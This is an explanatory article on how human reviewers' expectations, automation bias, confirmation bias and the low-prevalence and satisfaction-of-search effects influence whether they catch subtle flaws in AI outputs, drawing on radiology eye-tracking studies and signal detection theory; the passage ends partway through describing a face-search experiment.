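# How reviewers' expectations affect whether they catch subtle flaws in AI outputs

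## What does a reviewer do when checking an AI output, and where can expectation enter?

A person reviewing AI output examines it before anyone relies on it and decides whether it is acceptable and what, if anything, is wrong with it. Programmers review AI-written code, radiologists review the regions that software marks on a scan, and analysts review drafts and summaries. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act provides for human oversight of high-risk systems. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that how well a person finds a system's errors depends on how detectable the errors are, how able the person is, and what the person can do about them.

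The reviewer's expectations also influence the check. Most reviewers already trust or distrust the AI, or have been told how often it errs. These beliefs matter most for subtle flaws, which are errors that a quick reading does not reveal and that take search, expertise or outside evidence to find. The expected flaw rate, which is the share of outputs the reviewer believes to be flawed, can differ greatly from the flaw rate, which is the share that contain a flaw.

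### Four steps

Suppose a transport analyst is checking a four-page brief, written by an AI system, on whether to extend a bus line. The brief gives the line's yearly running cost as $2.1 million, but the operator's accounts show $2.7 million. It reports that daily passengers rose from 4,000 to 5,000, "a rise of 20%", when the correct figure is 25%. It also attributes the new passengers to last spring's fare cut, although a sentence two pages earlier mentions that the parallel railway closed for repairs in the same month as the fare cut. The prose is fluent and nothing in it looks odd.

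The analyst first has to choose where to look. Clarke, Nowakowska and Hunt (2019), in *Seeing Beyond Salience and Guidance*, describe visual search as a series of decisions about where to look next and how long to continue without finding anything, and they stress how much people's strategies differ. An influential model, summarised in *Quitting thresholds in visual search are impacted by target present detection times but not their variability*, has two stages. The searcher takes a rough look at the whole display, ranking the items by how closely they resemble the target, and then inspects them one by one from the top of the ranking. In a document, the analyst's beliefs about the author can determine the ranking. An analyst who has heard that AI systems invent references will open the sources and may find the wrong cost, but may never recalculate a percentage.

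Looking only in likely places can be a reasonable way to search. Wu and Wolfe (2019), in *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception*, compare it to looking for a pepper grinder in a kitchen, where a sensible person wouldn't start with the floor. They cite a study in which radiologists searched on average only 26% of the lung tissue in a scan, but that portion contained 75% of the nodules (small, possibly cancerous lumps). However, a reviewer who searches this way misses flaws in unlikely places, and a wrong belief about where the AI fails makes them skip more places than they should.

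The next step is recognition. The analyst may look at "20%" without doing the sum. Whether they treat the figure as a claim to test or just read it as part of the sentence depends on whether they doubt the arithmetic. Brunyé, Drew and colleagues (2019) note in *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* that clinicians sometimes have a hypothesis before they see the image, and then look at the image to test it.

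The analyst must then decide whether to report a doubt, such as that the remark about the fare cut seems a little hasty. A reviewer who believes the system is nearly always right may assume they misread the remark, while one who expects errors reports the doubt on the same evidence.

Finally, the analyst has to decide when to stop checking, and nothing signals that they have found the last flaw. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) sets out a leading account of visual search that separates this decision from the previous one. Searchers have one threshold for calling an item a target and another for how long they search before answering that there is none. Expecting few flaws could shift both thresholds, so that the analyst dismisses more doubts and stops sooner. In practice, a reviewer repeats these steps many times, claim by claim.

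### Skill and readiness to object

One reviewer can catch more flaws than another because they notice more or because they report them more readily. Signal detection theory, a model psychologists have long used for yes-or-no judgements under uncertainty, separates the two. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) applied it to people who oversee AI in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*. The theory starts from the catch rate, H, and the false-alarm rate, F. H, which many studies call the hit rate or sensitivity, is the share of flaws present that the reviewer reports. F is the share of sound items that the reviewer reports as flawed.

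In the model, each item leaves the reviewer with some amount of evidence that something is wrong, which a single number can stand for. The number varies from item to item, even among items that are equally sound. The simplest version has two bell curves of equal width, one for sound items and one for flawed items. The distance between their centres, in units of that width (one standard deviation), is discrimination, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime". The reviewer objects whenever the evidence exceeds a cut-off, the criterion, written c and measured from the midpoint between the two centres. Hence:

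H = Φ(d′/2 − c)

F = Φ(−d′/2 − c)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Researchers observe H and F and work backwards with z, the inverse of Φ. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, give the usual formulas:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) describe d′ as a measure of how different flawed work appears from sound work, and the criterion, c, as the point at which doubt becomes rejection. A c of zero is neutral, a positive c means the reviewer wants stronger evidence before objecting, and a negative c means the reviewer objects readily.

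The table shows how a reviewer with d′ = 2 would perform on 1,000 outputs, 100 of which contain a flaw, before and after moving the criterion from 0 to 0.7.

| | Criterion 0 | Criterion 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | 84% | 62% |
| False-alarm rate | 16% | 4.5% |
| Flawed outputs passed, of 100 | 16 | 38 |
| Sound outputs wrongly faulted, of 900 | 143 | 40 |
| Correct decisions, of 1,000 | 841 | 922 |

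The reviewer's skill is the same in both columns. More than twice as many flawed outputs get through in the second, but an organisation that scored its reviewers on accuracy would see an improvement, from 84% to 92% of decisions correct, because sound outputs are so much more common.

Expectation enters this model through the criterion. As *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) explains, the best criterion follows from the probability of a signal, the observer's d′, and the costs and benefits of each outcome. If p is the flaw rate, and correct decisions cost nothing, it is:

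c* = (1/d′) × ln[ ((1 − p)/p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss) ]

With d′ = 2 and misses and false alarms equally harmful, the best criterion is 0 when half of all outputs are flawed and 0.69 when one in five is. The shift in the table is almost exactly the one a rational reviewer would make after coming to believe that the flaw rate was 20% rather than 50%. If a missed flaw does four times the harm of a false alarm, the best criterion at 20% returns to 0. So reviewers who grow lax because flaws are rare are not necessarily irrational. They may be right about the flaw rate but wrong about how harmful each error is, or they may be wrong about the rate, since they can only go by the rate they expect. Experiments on visual search fit the model. Caruso and colleagues' pooled results show that when targets become rarer, the criterion moves a great deal and discrimination hardly changes.

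AI advice can also shift the criterion. Benk and Miller had 290 people judge whether a given theme was present in a set of 16 words, some without help and some with recommendations from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Those who saw recommendations needed less evidence to say a theme was present, but neither d′ nor overall accuracy differed reliably between the groups. Knowledge of the task improved discrimination but did not make the criterion more stable. The experiment bears on how advice changes standards of evidence, but only indirectly on review, because a hit meant finding a theme rather than an AI error.

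The model has weaknesses when applied to a document like the bus brief. It treats each judgement as a single yes or no, but a brief contains dozens of claims, and there is no agreed count of the places where a false alarm could occur. A reviewer may also reject a flawed brief because of a sentence that was fine. For this reason Chen and colleagues, whose overseers were themselves language models, separately counted the rejections that named the actual fault. A reviewer who stops early will also report fewer flaws and raise fewer false alarms, which can look like a stricter criterion in the totals. Finally, the two curves may differ in width. According to *Correcting for unequal variance in signal detection models using response time*, the usual d′ can then be too high for people who rarely say yes and too low for people who often do, and in extreme cases it can be zero for an observer with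 real ability. A study that finds suspicion raised or lowered reviewers' skill therefore needs to check whether unequal widths could explain the result.

### Three ways to miss a flaw

The criterion describes a reviewer's answers but not how the reviewer reached them. To study that process, researchers on medical images turned to eye tracking, in which cameras follow the reflection of infrared light from the eye and a computer works out where the person is looking. The gaze rests on one spot, a pause called a fixation, and then jumps to the next in a rapid movement called a saccade. The shortest pause that counts as a fixation differs between laboratories. Brunyé and colleagues give about a tenth of a second as an example, while *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026), an eye-tracking study of code review, uses a fifth. Dwell time is the total time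 the gaze rests within an area the researcher has marked out, such as a nodule or a block of code. Short saccades suggest close inspection, and long ones suggest skimming.

Asking reviewers where they looked is a poor way to find out. In an experiment that Wu and Wolfe describe, people viewed a scene for three seconds and then clicked on 12 places where they thought they had looked. They did no better than when they guessed where somebody else would have looked.

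From such recordings Harold Kundel, Calvin Nodine and their colleagues, who studied radiologists searching chest X-rays for lung nodules, drew a division of misses into three kinds that the field still uses:

- In a search error, the eyes never land on the abnormality. The bus analyst never opens the operator's accounts.
- In a recognition error, the eyes land on it too briefly for the person to register anything amiss. The analyst reads past "20%".
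- In a decision error, the person looks long or repeatedly and still does not report it. The analyst goes back to the fare-cut sentence twice and lets it stand.

The original lung studies used 600 milliseconds of looking as the cutoff between recognition and decision errors, while other researchers have used a full second. Decision errors were the largest group in the original studies, so carelessness about where to look can't fully explain the misses.

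Both boundaries are less exact than they sound. Whether someone "looked at" a spot depends on how far from the point of gaze that person can pick out the target. For faint lung nodules, one estimate was a radius of 3.5 degrees of visual angle, roughly the width of two thumbs held at arm's length. The time limit is ambiguous because a long look may mean that the person recognised the abnormality and then dismissed it or, as Brunyé and colleagues point out, that the person could not make it out. *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"*, a review of errors in searches with several targets, adds that different abnormalities take different times to recognise, so any single cut-off will put some misses in the wrong class.

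### Automation bias and confirmation bias

Automation bias is one of two biases that recur in explanations of why expectations mislead reviewers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines it as the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. This bias can lead people to follow wrong advice (errors of commission) or to overlook a problem because the system raised no alarm (errors of omission).

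Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, distinguish a weak and a strong form of automation bias by what people do with contrary evidence. In the weak form, people follow the system, or treat its silence as a sign that nothing is wrong, without consulting evidence within easy reach. The paper's example is an experiment in which 120 final-year medical students prescribed drugs in a simulated system. In the simpler cases, wrong advice raised errors of commission by 65.8% compared with no advice, partly because students looked up less of the information that could have exposed the mistake. In the strong form, people attend to the contrary evidence and follow the system anyway. The paper's example is a study in which 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue, first alone and then with an AI's estimate. They abandoned their own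 judgement for the AI's in 67 of 560 assisted estimates, which improved the result in 29 cases and overturned a correct estimate in 38.

Jovchevski and colleagues define trust as excessive when it exceeds what the system's performance warrants, however confident or unsure the person feels. This answers the objection that an unsure expert does well to defer to a good system. The definition is sound, but it makes strong automation bias hard to identify from single cases, because justified trust will sometimes end in error too. Distinguishing strong from weak automation bias is still useful because they affect different steps of a review. An analyst with weak automation bias doesn't open the operator's accounts, while one with strong automation bias opens them at the right page but still leaves the AI's figure in the brief.

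*The Measurement of Individual Differences in Cognitive Biases*, following the psychologist Raymond Nickerson, defines confirmation bias as the tendency to seek, interpret, favour and recall information that supports what one already believes. Its separable parts include which evidence people look for and how much weight they give to what they find. Even fair-minded people can show it. *Motivated explanation* describes how such a person may first ask whether a view is defensible and only then whether it is false; if the first search goes well, the second seems hardly worth the effort. Confirmation bias can also work against the machine. A reviewer who is sure that the brief is bad, and reads every loose phrase as a blunder, shows confirmation bias but not automation bias.

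### How far radiology is a guide

Much of the best evidence on these questions comes from studies of radiologists, who are experts searching for rare and subtle abnormalities under time pressure, where a miss has consequences. Biopsies and later scans often establish what was really there, so researchers can count misses. Researchers can also choose what share of the images in a study are abnormal. Few other kinds of review offer all of this, or have several decades of eye-tracking records.

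The comparison with radiology has limits because an image shows its contents all at once. Wu and Wolfe report that radiologists who saw a chest X-ray for only a fifth of a second still classified about 70% of cases correctly, but no one can judge a contract or a program at a glance. A nodule is in one place and looks at least faintly different from the tissue around it, whereas a wrong cost figure looks just like a right one, and the evidence against it is in another document. To find the faulty inference in the bus brief, a reviewer has to connect two sentences that are pages apart. The reviewer can look at both for as long as a radiologist looks at a suspicious shadow and still not connect them.

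Reviewers have to understand text, code and arguments as well as search them for flaws, and Khojah and colleagues describe comprehension as a central challenge of code review. In their experiment, 32 software practitioners reviewed Python files in which some passages were labelled as AI-generated. Participants fixated longer on labelled code, by up to 60% where it was more complex, while the length of their saccades hardly changed. The researchers had put faults into the files but did not score who found them, so the extra time could have gone into checking the code or into working out what it did.

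## Does being told to expect few or many flaws change what reviewers find?

Reviewers usually base their beliefs about the flaw rate on their experience of it, so in ordinary work it is hard to tell whether the belief or the experience affects their search. Radiology researchers have separated the two by showing radiologists the same images more than once and changing only what they say about the images beforehand.

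### Stated counts on chest X-rays

In *The effect of abnormality-prevalence expectation on expert observer performance and visual search*, Reed, Ryan and colleagues (2011) asked 22 experienced radiologists to look for lung nodules in 30 chest X-rays, 15 of which were abnormal. Each radiologist read the whole set twice, and the researchers varied how many images they said were abnormal. They told one group 9 before one reading and 15 before the other, a second group 15 and 22, and a third group 15 before one reading and no number before the other.

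Radiologists spent significantly longer on each image and made significantly more eye fixations when they were told to expect more abnormal images. According to Health Imaging's *Radiology*, a trade-press report on the experiment, the group that was given a number only once also searched longer when it was given no number.

Accuracy hardly changed. The researchers measured it by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a reader rates a random abnormal image as more suspicious than a random normal one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect reading gives 1. One group scored 0.91 when told 9 and 0.93 when told 15. Another scored 0.87 when told 15 and 0.85 when told 22. The remaining group scored 0.92 with a number and 0.91 without.

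However, AUC measures discrimination and does not depend on the criterion, so radiologists could become much readier to report nodules without changing their AUC. Reed and colleagues had also predicted more false alarms after high counts and more misses after low ones, and their results did not support this. But the expected shift was small. In the simplest signal detection model, an AUC of 0.92 corresponds to a d′ of 2. If misses and false alarms are equally bad, a rational reader with that d′ should catch 84% of abnormal images when they believe 50% of images are abnormal, and 72% when they believe 30% are. That is a difference of about two in 15 abnormal images, which could easily go undetected with groups of seven or eight readers.

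Reed, Chow and colleagues (2014), in *Can prevalence expectations drive radiologists' behavior?*, later analysed normal and abnormal images separately. In every group, radiologists looked at normal images longer and made more fixations when they expected more abnormal images. On abnormal images, viewing time rose significantly in only one group, and the number of fixations rose significantly in two. The group told 9 and 15 also gave normal images higher confidence ratings at the higher count, which hints that its judgement had shifted too. The 2014 paper has the same number of radiologists, the same groups and the same counts as the 2011 paper, so it would be unwise to treat the two as independent confirmations.

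### Why expecting more means searching longer

Fanshawe (2015), in *An empirical investigation into the role of subjective prior probability*, used probability theory to explain the longer searches. Let π be the reader's initial probability that an image contains a nodule, and p the share of possible places searched so far without finding one. If the reader never overlooks a nodule in a place already searched, the probability that the image contains one is now:

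(1 − p)π / (1 − pπ)

A reader who starts out thinking there is a 50% chance of a nodule and finds nothing in half the places should lower that estimate to one in three. If readers stop searching once the probability drops below 5%, one who starts at 10% has to search 53% of the places, and one who starts at 50% has to search 95%. Readers who use the same threshold therefore have to search much more when flaws are common.

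Fanshawe fitted this formula to the average times that radiologists spent on normal images in Reed and colleagues' two papers. Each cell of the table has two figures, one from each paper.

| Stated share of abnormal images | Seconds per normal image | Estimated share of places searched |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10.3 and 8.5 | 56% and 45% |
| 50% | 14.9 and 14.5 | 81% and 77% |
| 73% | 17.1 and 18.3 | 93% and 97% |

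The fit assumes that the radiologists believed the stated counts, searched at a steady pace and always stopped at the same remaining probability, which works out to slightly under 20%. Taken literally, it also implies that they searched only about half the places properly when told the lowest count. They should then have missed many more nodules than when told 15, but their accuracy barely differed. When they expected more nodules, they probably spent some of the extra time rechecking places.

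### Patient histories

Radiologists in a clinic aren't told how many of the day's images are abnormal, so they form their expectations from other information, such as the patient's history. Littlefair, Mello-Thoms and colleagues (2016), in *Increasing Prevalence Expectation in Thoracic Radiology Leads to Overcall*, therefore gave 33 board-certified radiologists patient histories instead of the number of abnormal images. The radiologists read 47 chest X-rays, ten of which had a single nodule, under two of three conditions: they were told the patients had previously had cancer, told the patients were visa applicants, or given no history.

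Ten radiologists read the images under both descriptions, "cancer patients" and "visa applicants". Their median specificity, the share of normal images a reader correctly passes, was 54% under the cancer description and 70% under the visa description. A typical reader therefore raised false alarms on about 17 of the 37 normal images under the first and 11 under the second. The median share of nodules found and correctly located was 70% under the cancer description and 65% under the visa description, a difference that could easily be due to chance. *Increasing Prevalence Expectation in Thoracic Radiology Leads to Overcall* reports that eight of the ten readers had lower specificity under the cancer description, including one who scored 22% under it and 73% under the visa description.

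The evidence for overcalling is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The researchers compared three pairs of conditions on three measures each, and of the nine comparisons, only this one was significant (P = 0.02). If histories had no effect and the nine tests were independent, the chance of at least one result this strong would still be about one in six. The readings without a history also don't fit a simple pattern. Radiologists who read with the "cancer" history and with no history had a slightly higher median specificity with "cancer", and those who read with the "visa" history and with no history had the same median in both conditions.

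Littlefair, Brennan and colleagues (2017), in *Does Expectation of Abnormality Affect the Search Pattern of Radiologists*, recorded the eye movements of 17 experienced radiologists as they read 57 chest X-rays, ten of them abnormal, with different clinical information. The radiologists searched longer when the information suggested a high rate of abnormality than when it suggested a low one. When they expected few abnormalities, they also spent less time looking at the lesions they correctly identified. This measure leaves out missed lesions, so it cannot show whether the shorter looks caused any misses. In the 2011 experiment, radiologists also searched the image longer when they expected more abnormalities, but the result for detected lesions was the opposite. Health Imaging reports that the time spent on each one fell as the stated count rose.

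Telling reviewers where a flaw is affects them differently from telling them how many flaws to expect. In Littlefair, Brennan and colleagues (2016), *Outcomes Knowledge May Bias Radiological Decision-making*, 12 board-certified radiologists read 40 chest X-rays, half of them abnormal. For the first reading, the researchers told them only that the patients had been coughing for at least three weeks. Two weeks later, the radiologists read the same images again without being told they were the same. This time the researchers said that every patient had since been diagnosed with a lung tumour, and named the lobe.

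The radiologists then found and correctly located more nodules. They raised more false alarms inside the named lobe and fewer elsewhere, as if they had lowered their criterion for reporting a nodule in that lobe and raised it in the others. The shares of abnormal images they called abnormal and normal images they called normal did not change. Since the informed reading always came second and the hint included a location, the experiment provides little evidence about the effect of expecting more tumours. It does suggest that a warning about a specific place can improve reviewers' search there and make them less inclined to report anything elsewhere.

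Fawver, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Seeing isn't necessarily believing*, examined how the quality of contextual information affects radiologists' decisions, and how the underlying mental processes vary with experience and diagnostic accuracy. They report that misleading context influenced bias in the radiologists' perception and judgement. This doesn't contradict the stable accuracy in Reed and colleagues' experiment, because context can direct a radiologist towards a particular finding as well as suggest how often to expect abnormalities.

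### A search that readers could not prolong

*Do prevalence expectations affect patterns of visual search and decision-making* (Fanshawe, Phillips and colleagues, 2016) reported a largely null result in CT colonography, in which radiologists look for polyps in a simulated flight through the colon. Thirteen trainee radiologists watched the same ten 30-second videos three times in different orders, and clicked a mouse when they saw a likely polyp. Five of the videos contained one. The trainees believed they were watching three different sets of videos, from populations in which 20%, 50% or 80% of cases were abnormal.

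| | Told 20% | Told 50% | Told 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polyps found | 71% | 86% | 75% |
| Viewings with a false alarm | 30% | 37% | 39% |
| Mouse clicks per video | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.97 |

Nearly all the eye-movement measures stayed the same. Trainees took about half a second to look at a polyp once it appeared, whatever they had been told. The only significant difference in the table is between detection rates of 71% and 86%. The rate was lower when trainees were told 80% than when they were told 50%, which is evidence against the idea that expecting more polyps improves detection. Two difficult videos probably account for most of the variation, because almost everyone found the polyps in the other three.

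The design explains part of the null result. Radiologists search a still image longer when they expect more abnormalities, but the trainees could not do this because the videos ran at a fixed speed and they could not pause or rewind them. The trainees' gaze reached the polyp in 185 of 190 viewings, so nearly all their misses were errors of recognition or decision. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how expectations affect people's judgment of what they see than of how expectations affect when they stop looking.

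The longer search is the best supported of these effects. It appeared with both stated counts and patient histories, and was absent in only one task, where readers could not control the time. The evidence on accuracy is mixed. Stated counts produced no reliable change, histories produced one significant rise in false alarms, and the result for polyps was uneven. The chest X-ray and colonography experiments had between 12 and 33 participants, and the significant result on false alarms came from ten participants, so a moderate change in the catch rate could have gone undetected.

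### When flaws really are rare

Lowering the actual rate has a much larger effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) summarises early experiments by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues, in which people missed 7% of targets when 50% of displays contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Researchers have since found this low-prevalence effect in simulated baggage screening, searches for letters and road hazards, and medical images. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016) notes that it also affects trained radiologists and airport security officers.

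The effect matters in practice because screening targets are usually rare. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* (2016) puts the rate in North American breast screening at three or four cancers per 1,000 women. It also distinguishes screening from older vigilance studies, in which people watched for signals that soon disappeared. A mammogram stays on the screen until the radiologist moves on, so the radiologist won't miss a cancer just by looking away at the wrong moment.

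Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested the effect in a working clinic. Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of 14 radiologists, which raised the cancer rate only from about 0.3% to about 1%. One radiologist read each added case. Nine months after this phase ended, six of the radiologists read all 100 mammograms in a laboratory session, where the cancer rate was 50%.

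The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. They wrongly flagged 20% of the healthy cases in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, a difference that was not statistically significant. All six laboratory readers found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, and at least one reader found each of the other eight, so all 15 were visible enough for a radiologist to catch.

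The study does not show that rarity caused the whole difference. Radiologists in the laboratory knew that they were in an experiment and that no patient depended on the result. Evans and colleagues argue that this should have made them less careful, if anything. Applying the formulas from signal detection theory to the reported rates gives a criterion (c) of 0.16 in the clinic and −0.28 in the laboratory, which is the direction expected if rarity had an effect. But d′ also differs, at about 1.4 in the clinic and 1.8 in the laboratory. Incomplete searches, other differences between the two settings, or the pooling of different readers' results could produce that gap.

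Laboratory studies show more clearly how the criterion changes. Evans and colleagues describe work by David Gur's group in which the rate of abnormal images did not change radiologists' AUC, although a later reanalysis found a change in confidence ratings that would fit a shift in criterion. In a meta-analysis of 62 comparisons from 29 publications, Caruso and colleagues found that the criterion was on average 1.8 standard deviations stricter when targets were rare, and that shifts were larger when the rates differed more. The true average may be smaller, because small studies tended to report the most extreme shifts, and fewer than half of about 140 eligible comparisons had usable data.

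People do not always miss rare targets more often than common ones. Nakashima, Kobayashi and colleagues (2013), in *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, had radiologists and novices search for three kinds of lesion whose frequencies ranged from 2% to 40%. The novices missed all three equally often, while the radiologists missed the most frequent kind more than the others. Evidently, what experts know about particular lesions can matter more than how often those lesions appear in the experiment.

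### Competing explanations

In the two-threshold account of search, people can both apply a stricter criterion for reporting a target and stop searching earlier when targets are rare. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* (2017) emphasises earlier stopping, citing eye-tracking research in which most misses of rare targets happened because people never inspected the target. Asking reviewers to be less hesitant about reporting doubts would not prevent these search errors.

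Stopping a search early cannot fully explain why people miss rare targets, because they also miss them when monitoring a continuously changing display, where there is no separate search to end after each item. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* (2024) attributes these misses in dynamic search to how strongly an item must register before people respond to it.

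Repetition may also contribute. People who answer "nothing there" hundreds of times can start pressing that key out of habit before they have finished looking. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* attributes misses to this habit in some circumstances. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (2026) proposes instead that people disengage more often when targets are rare, and miss the targets that appear while their minds wander. These mechanisms can operate together, but they call for different remedies, because a reviewer who has stopped paying attention needs something other than a reminder to doubt.

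### Why a stated rate and an experienced rate differ

Part of the contrast comes from the rates that researchers chose. The stated rates in the radiology experiments went no lower than 20%, while most of the low-prevalence conditions in Caruso and colleagues' meta-analysis were between 2% and 5%. A reader with a d′ of 2 and equal costs for both kinds of error should raise the criterion by 0.42 if the expected rate falls from 50% to 30%, and by 2.3 if it falls from 50% to 1%. There is therefore no reason to expect the two kinds of experiment to show effects of the same size, and the radiology studies do not show what radiologists would do if they sincerely believed that one image in a hundred was abnormal.

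People may also not believe the number they are told. Reed and colleagues acknowledged that their radiologists might not have expected the stated number of abnormal images. For example, a radiologist who was told that nine of 30 images were abnormal, and had already found nine after 18 images, would have had good reason to disregard the number.

Experiencing a low rate of flaws can also affect reviewers in ways that being told the rate does not, because hours without a find can bore them and make pressing the same key a habit. Caruso and colleagues found that the criterion shifted more in experiments that told people after every item whether they had answered correctly. They suggest that people may learn the low rate implicitly, without adopting a deliberate strategy. When targets are rare, feedback after each item mostly confirms that there was nothing to find, and people gradually come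 to expect nothing. Summaries after a block of items had no reliable effect, although all six estimates came from one publication.

Without feedback, the effect can disappear. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments on identifying cancerous blood cells in which neither novices nor experts reliably shifted their criterion unless they received feedback. In some tasks where people classify items one at a time, the shift reverses: as a category becomes rarer, people start to include items they would previously have left out. A reviewer who did this would start to report trivial imperfections as flaws once serious flaws became scarce.

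Belief still matters when it comes from feedback. In an experiment described by Caruso and colleagues, researchers kept targets rare but falsely told participants that some of their correct "absent" answers were misses. The participants became readier to report targets and found more of them. Wolfe and colleagues got a similar result with short bursts of frequent targets. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (2017), this was the only one of their seven attempted remedies that helped people find rare targets, and it also increased false alarms. So the contrast is less between belief and reality than between beliefs people read in an instruction and beliefs they form item by item.

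### As AI models make fewer errors

When a team adopts a better AI model, flaws become rarer and its reviewers move closer to the low-prevalence condition. If they behave like the mammographers, they would miss 12% of flaws when flaws are common and 30% when they are rare. If 10% of the old model's outputs and 1% of the new model's contain a flaw, then of every 1,000 outputs, 12 flawed ones would escape review with the old model and three with the new one. The number of missed flaws would fall fourfold instead of tenfold because reviewers would miss a larger share of them.

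This illustration assumes that the effect carries over from images to text and code, where its size may well differ. Reviewers of AI output rarely learn after each item whether they were right, and in the visual experiments the lack of such feedback weakened or removed the shift in criterion. But reviewers do learn something from the flaws they find. A reviewer who catches three flaws in 100 outputs may conclude that the flaw rate is 3%, even if they missed another two. If they then spend less time searching, they will miss more flaws, and the apparent rate will fall further. Subtle flaws are the most likely to be missing from the reviewer's estimate because reviewers tend not to notice them.

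Telling reviewers that the model still makes mistakes is unlikely to solve the problem alone. In the chest X-ray experiments, higher stated counts reliably made radiologists look longer but did not measurably improve their accuracy. Longer review times after such a warning therefore don't show that reviewers are catching more flaws.

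## Do reviewers stop looking after they find the first flaw?

A reviewer's expectations also change during a review, most abruptly when they find a flaw. An analyst who discovers that the bus brief understates the running cost by $600,000 may feel that they now know what is wrong with it, and read the remaining pages less closely. Radiologists have worried about this since the 1960s. According to *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"*, early writers thought that a radiologist who found one abnormality became satisfied with the meaning of the image and stopped searching too soon. They called this effect "satisfaction of search". The paper cites an estimate that such errors account for up to a third of certain kinds of reading error in radiology.

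The name implies an explanation that later turned out to be doubtful, so psychologists who took up the problem around 2010 adopted the neutral term "subsequent search miss" for a target missed because the searcher found another one first. The older phrase is still common, but people use it for different things. In Orenstein's *The Gorilla in the Room*, a 2021 article in a radiology magazine, one radiologist equates it with confirmation bias, while another says that it is a failure of perception and that radiologists do keep searching.

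### The same image with and without a second abnormality

Kevin Berbaum and his colleagues at the University of Iowa developed the standard experiment, described in *Satisfaction of Search in Diagnostic Radiology* (Berbaum, Franken et al., 1990). The researchers take an image with a real abnormality and add a simulated nodule elsewhere in a copy. Radiologists read both versions, and the researchers score only what the radiologists say about the original abnormality. Since that abnormality is identical in both versions, any difference in how well radiologists detect it must come from the nodule. In the 1990 experiment, accuracy was significantly lower when the nodule was present.

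This comparison doesn't account for which abnormality the radiologist found first, or whether they found the nodule at all. To isolate the effect of finding something, psychologists used simpler displays in which they could record the order. Typically, people search for Ts among L-like shapes. Some Ts are dark and easy to see, and others are faint. The researchers compare how often people find a faint T when it is the only target with how often they find one after finding a dark one. Fleck, Samei and Mitroff (2010) ran ten experiments with untrained searchers and non-medical images, and showed that the effect isn't peculiar to radiology. Its size depended on how common each type of target was, time pressure, rewards, and how many targets people expected.

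Some experiments find no effect. In *Multiple diagnostic task performance in CT examination of the chest* (2013), Schartz, Berbaum and colleagues had 15 radiology residents and fellows look for subtle lung nodules in CT scans with and without other abnormalities. The other abnormalities did not make them worse at finding the nodules, possibly because they found so few in either case. In one experiment in *How did I miss that?*, people searched for specific objects and broad categories of object at the same time. They missed 4% of the specific targets and 35% of the categorical ones, but they missed the categorical ones about as often whether or not a specific target was also present.

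### Why the effect looked larger than it is

Many of the psychological experiments used a calculation that exaggerates the effect. Becker, Anderson and Brascamp (2020) explain how in *A novel, unbiased approach to evaluating subsequent search misses*.

Suppose reviewers check 1,000 documents that each contain two flaws. They find flaw A 70% of the time when it is the only flaw, and flaw B 90% of the time, and finding one doesn't affect whether they find the other. They will then find B in 900 documents and both flaws in 630. If they find A second in 80% of those 630, they find B and then A in 504 documents, and A and then B in the other 126.

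To test whether finding B interferes with the search for A, researchers usually kept only the cases in which people found B first. Here those are the 504 documents in which reviewers went on to find A and the 270 in which they found only B, so the catch rate for A after B is 504 out of 774, or 65%. This appears to be a loss of five percentage points from 70%, even though we assumed no loss, because the calculation leaves out the 126 documents in which A was easy enough to be found first but keeps all the misses.

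In general, if a is the catch rate for A alone and s is the share of double finds in which A comes second, the catch rate to expect for A after B when the two are independent is:

a × s / (a × s + 1 − a)

The catch rate for B cancels out. The bias increases as flaw A becomes harder to find and as the order becomes less predictable. If reviewers find A only half the time, and are as likely to find it first as second, the formula gives 33%, so their catch rate would appear to drop by 17 percentage points even though they did nothing wrong.

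Becker and colleagues applied the correction to two of their own experiments, in which a total of 59 students searched for Ts and Os. The usual calculation had shown a significant effect in both experiments, but the effect disappeared after the correction. The data favoured no effect by odds of between 4.5 and 7 to 1. In a third data set, from another laboratory, the correction roughly halved the effect but left it clearly significant. That laboratory had tried to remove the bias by comparing displays with identical layouts, but this reduced the effect by only 8%. Layout was a poor guide to how hard a target would be to find on a given occasion.

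The correction matters less for radiology because many experiments there counted every detection, in any order. But it does matter for some. Becker and colleagues quote one experiment in which the effect was significant only when the researchers restricted the analysis to the 85% of cases in which radiologists had reported the added abnormality.

A related problem is that the measured effect depends on the baseline. In *Great expectations* (2021), slightly different instructions gave one group of searchers higher expectations than the other. The groups found both targets in a display about equally often (53% and 56% of the time), but they differed significantly on the standard measures of subsequent search misses, which compare performance on second targets with performance on single targets. A change in how well people find single targets can therefore look like a change in how often they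 miss a second target after finding the first.

*Satisfaction of search* (Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence that the effect is real. The researchers hid semi-transparent faces in photographs of forests and jungles, which people without training could search in place of medical images. A scene could contain an obvious face, a faint face, both or neither. Each scene with two faces also had two versions with only one of them, and each participant saw just one of the three versions. Sixty members of the public searched the scenes, followed by 18 radiologists at a congress in Vienna. The researchers asked participants to spend no more than 30 seconds per scene on average.

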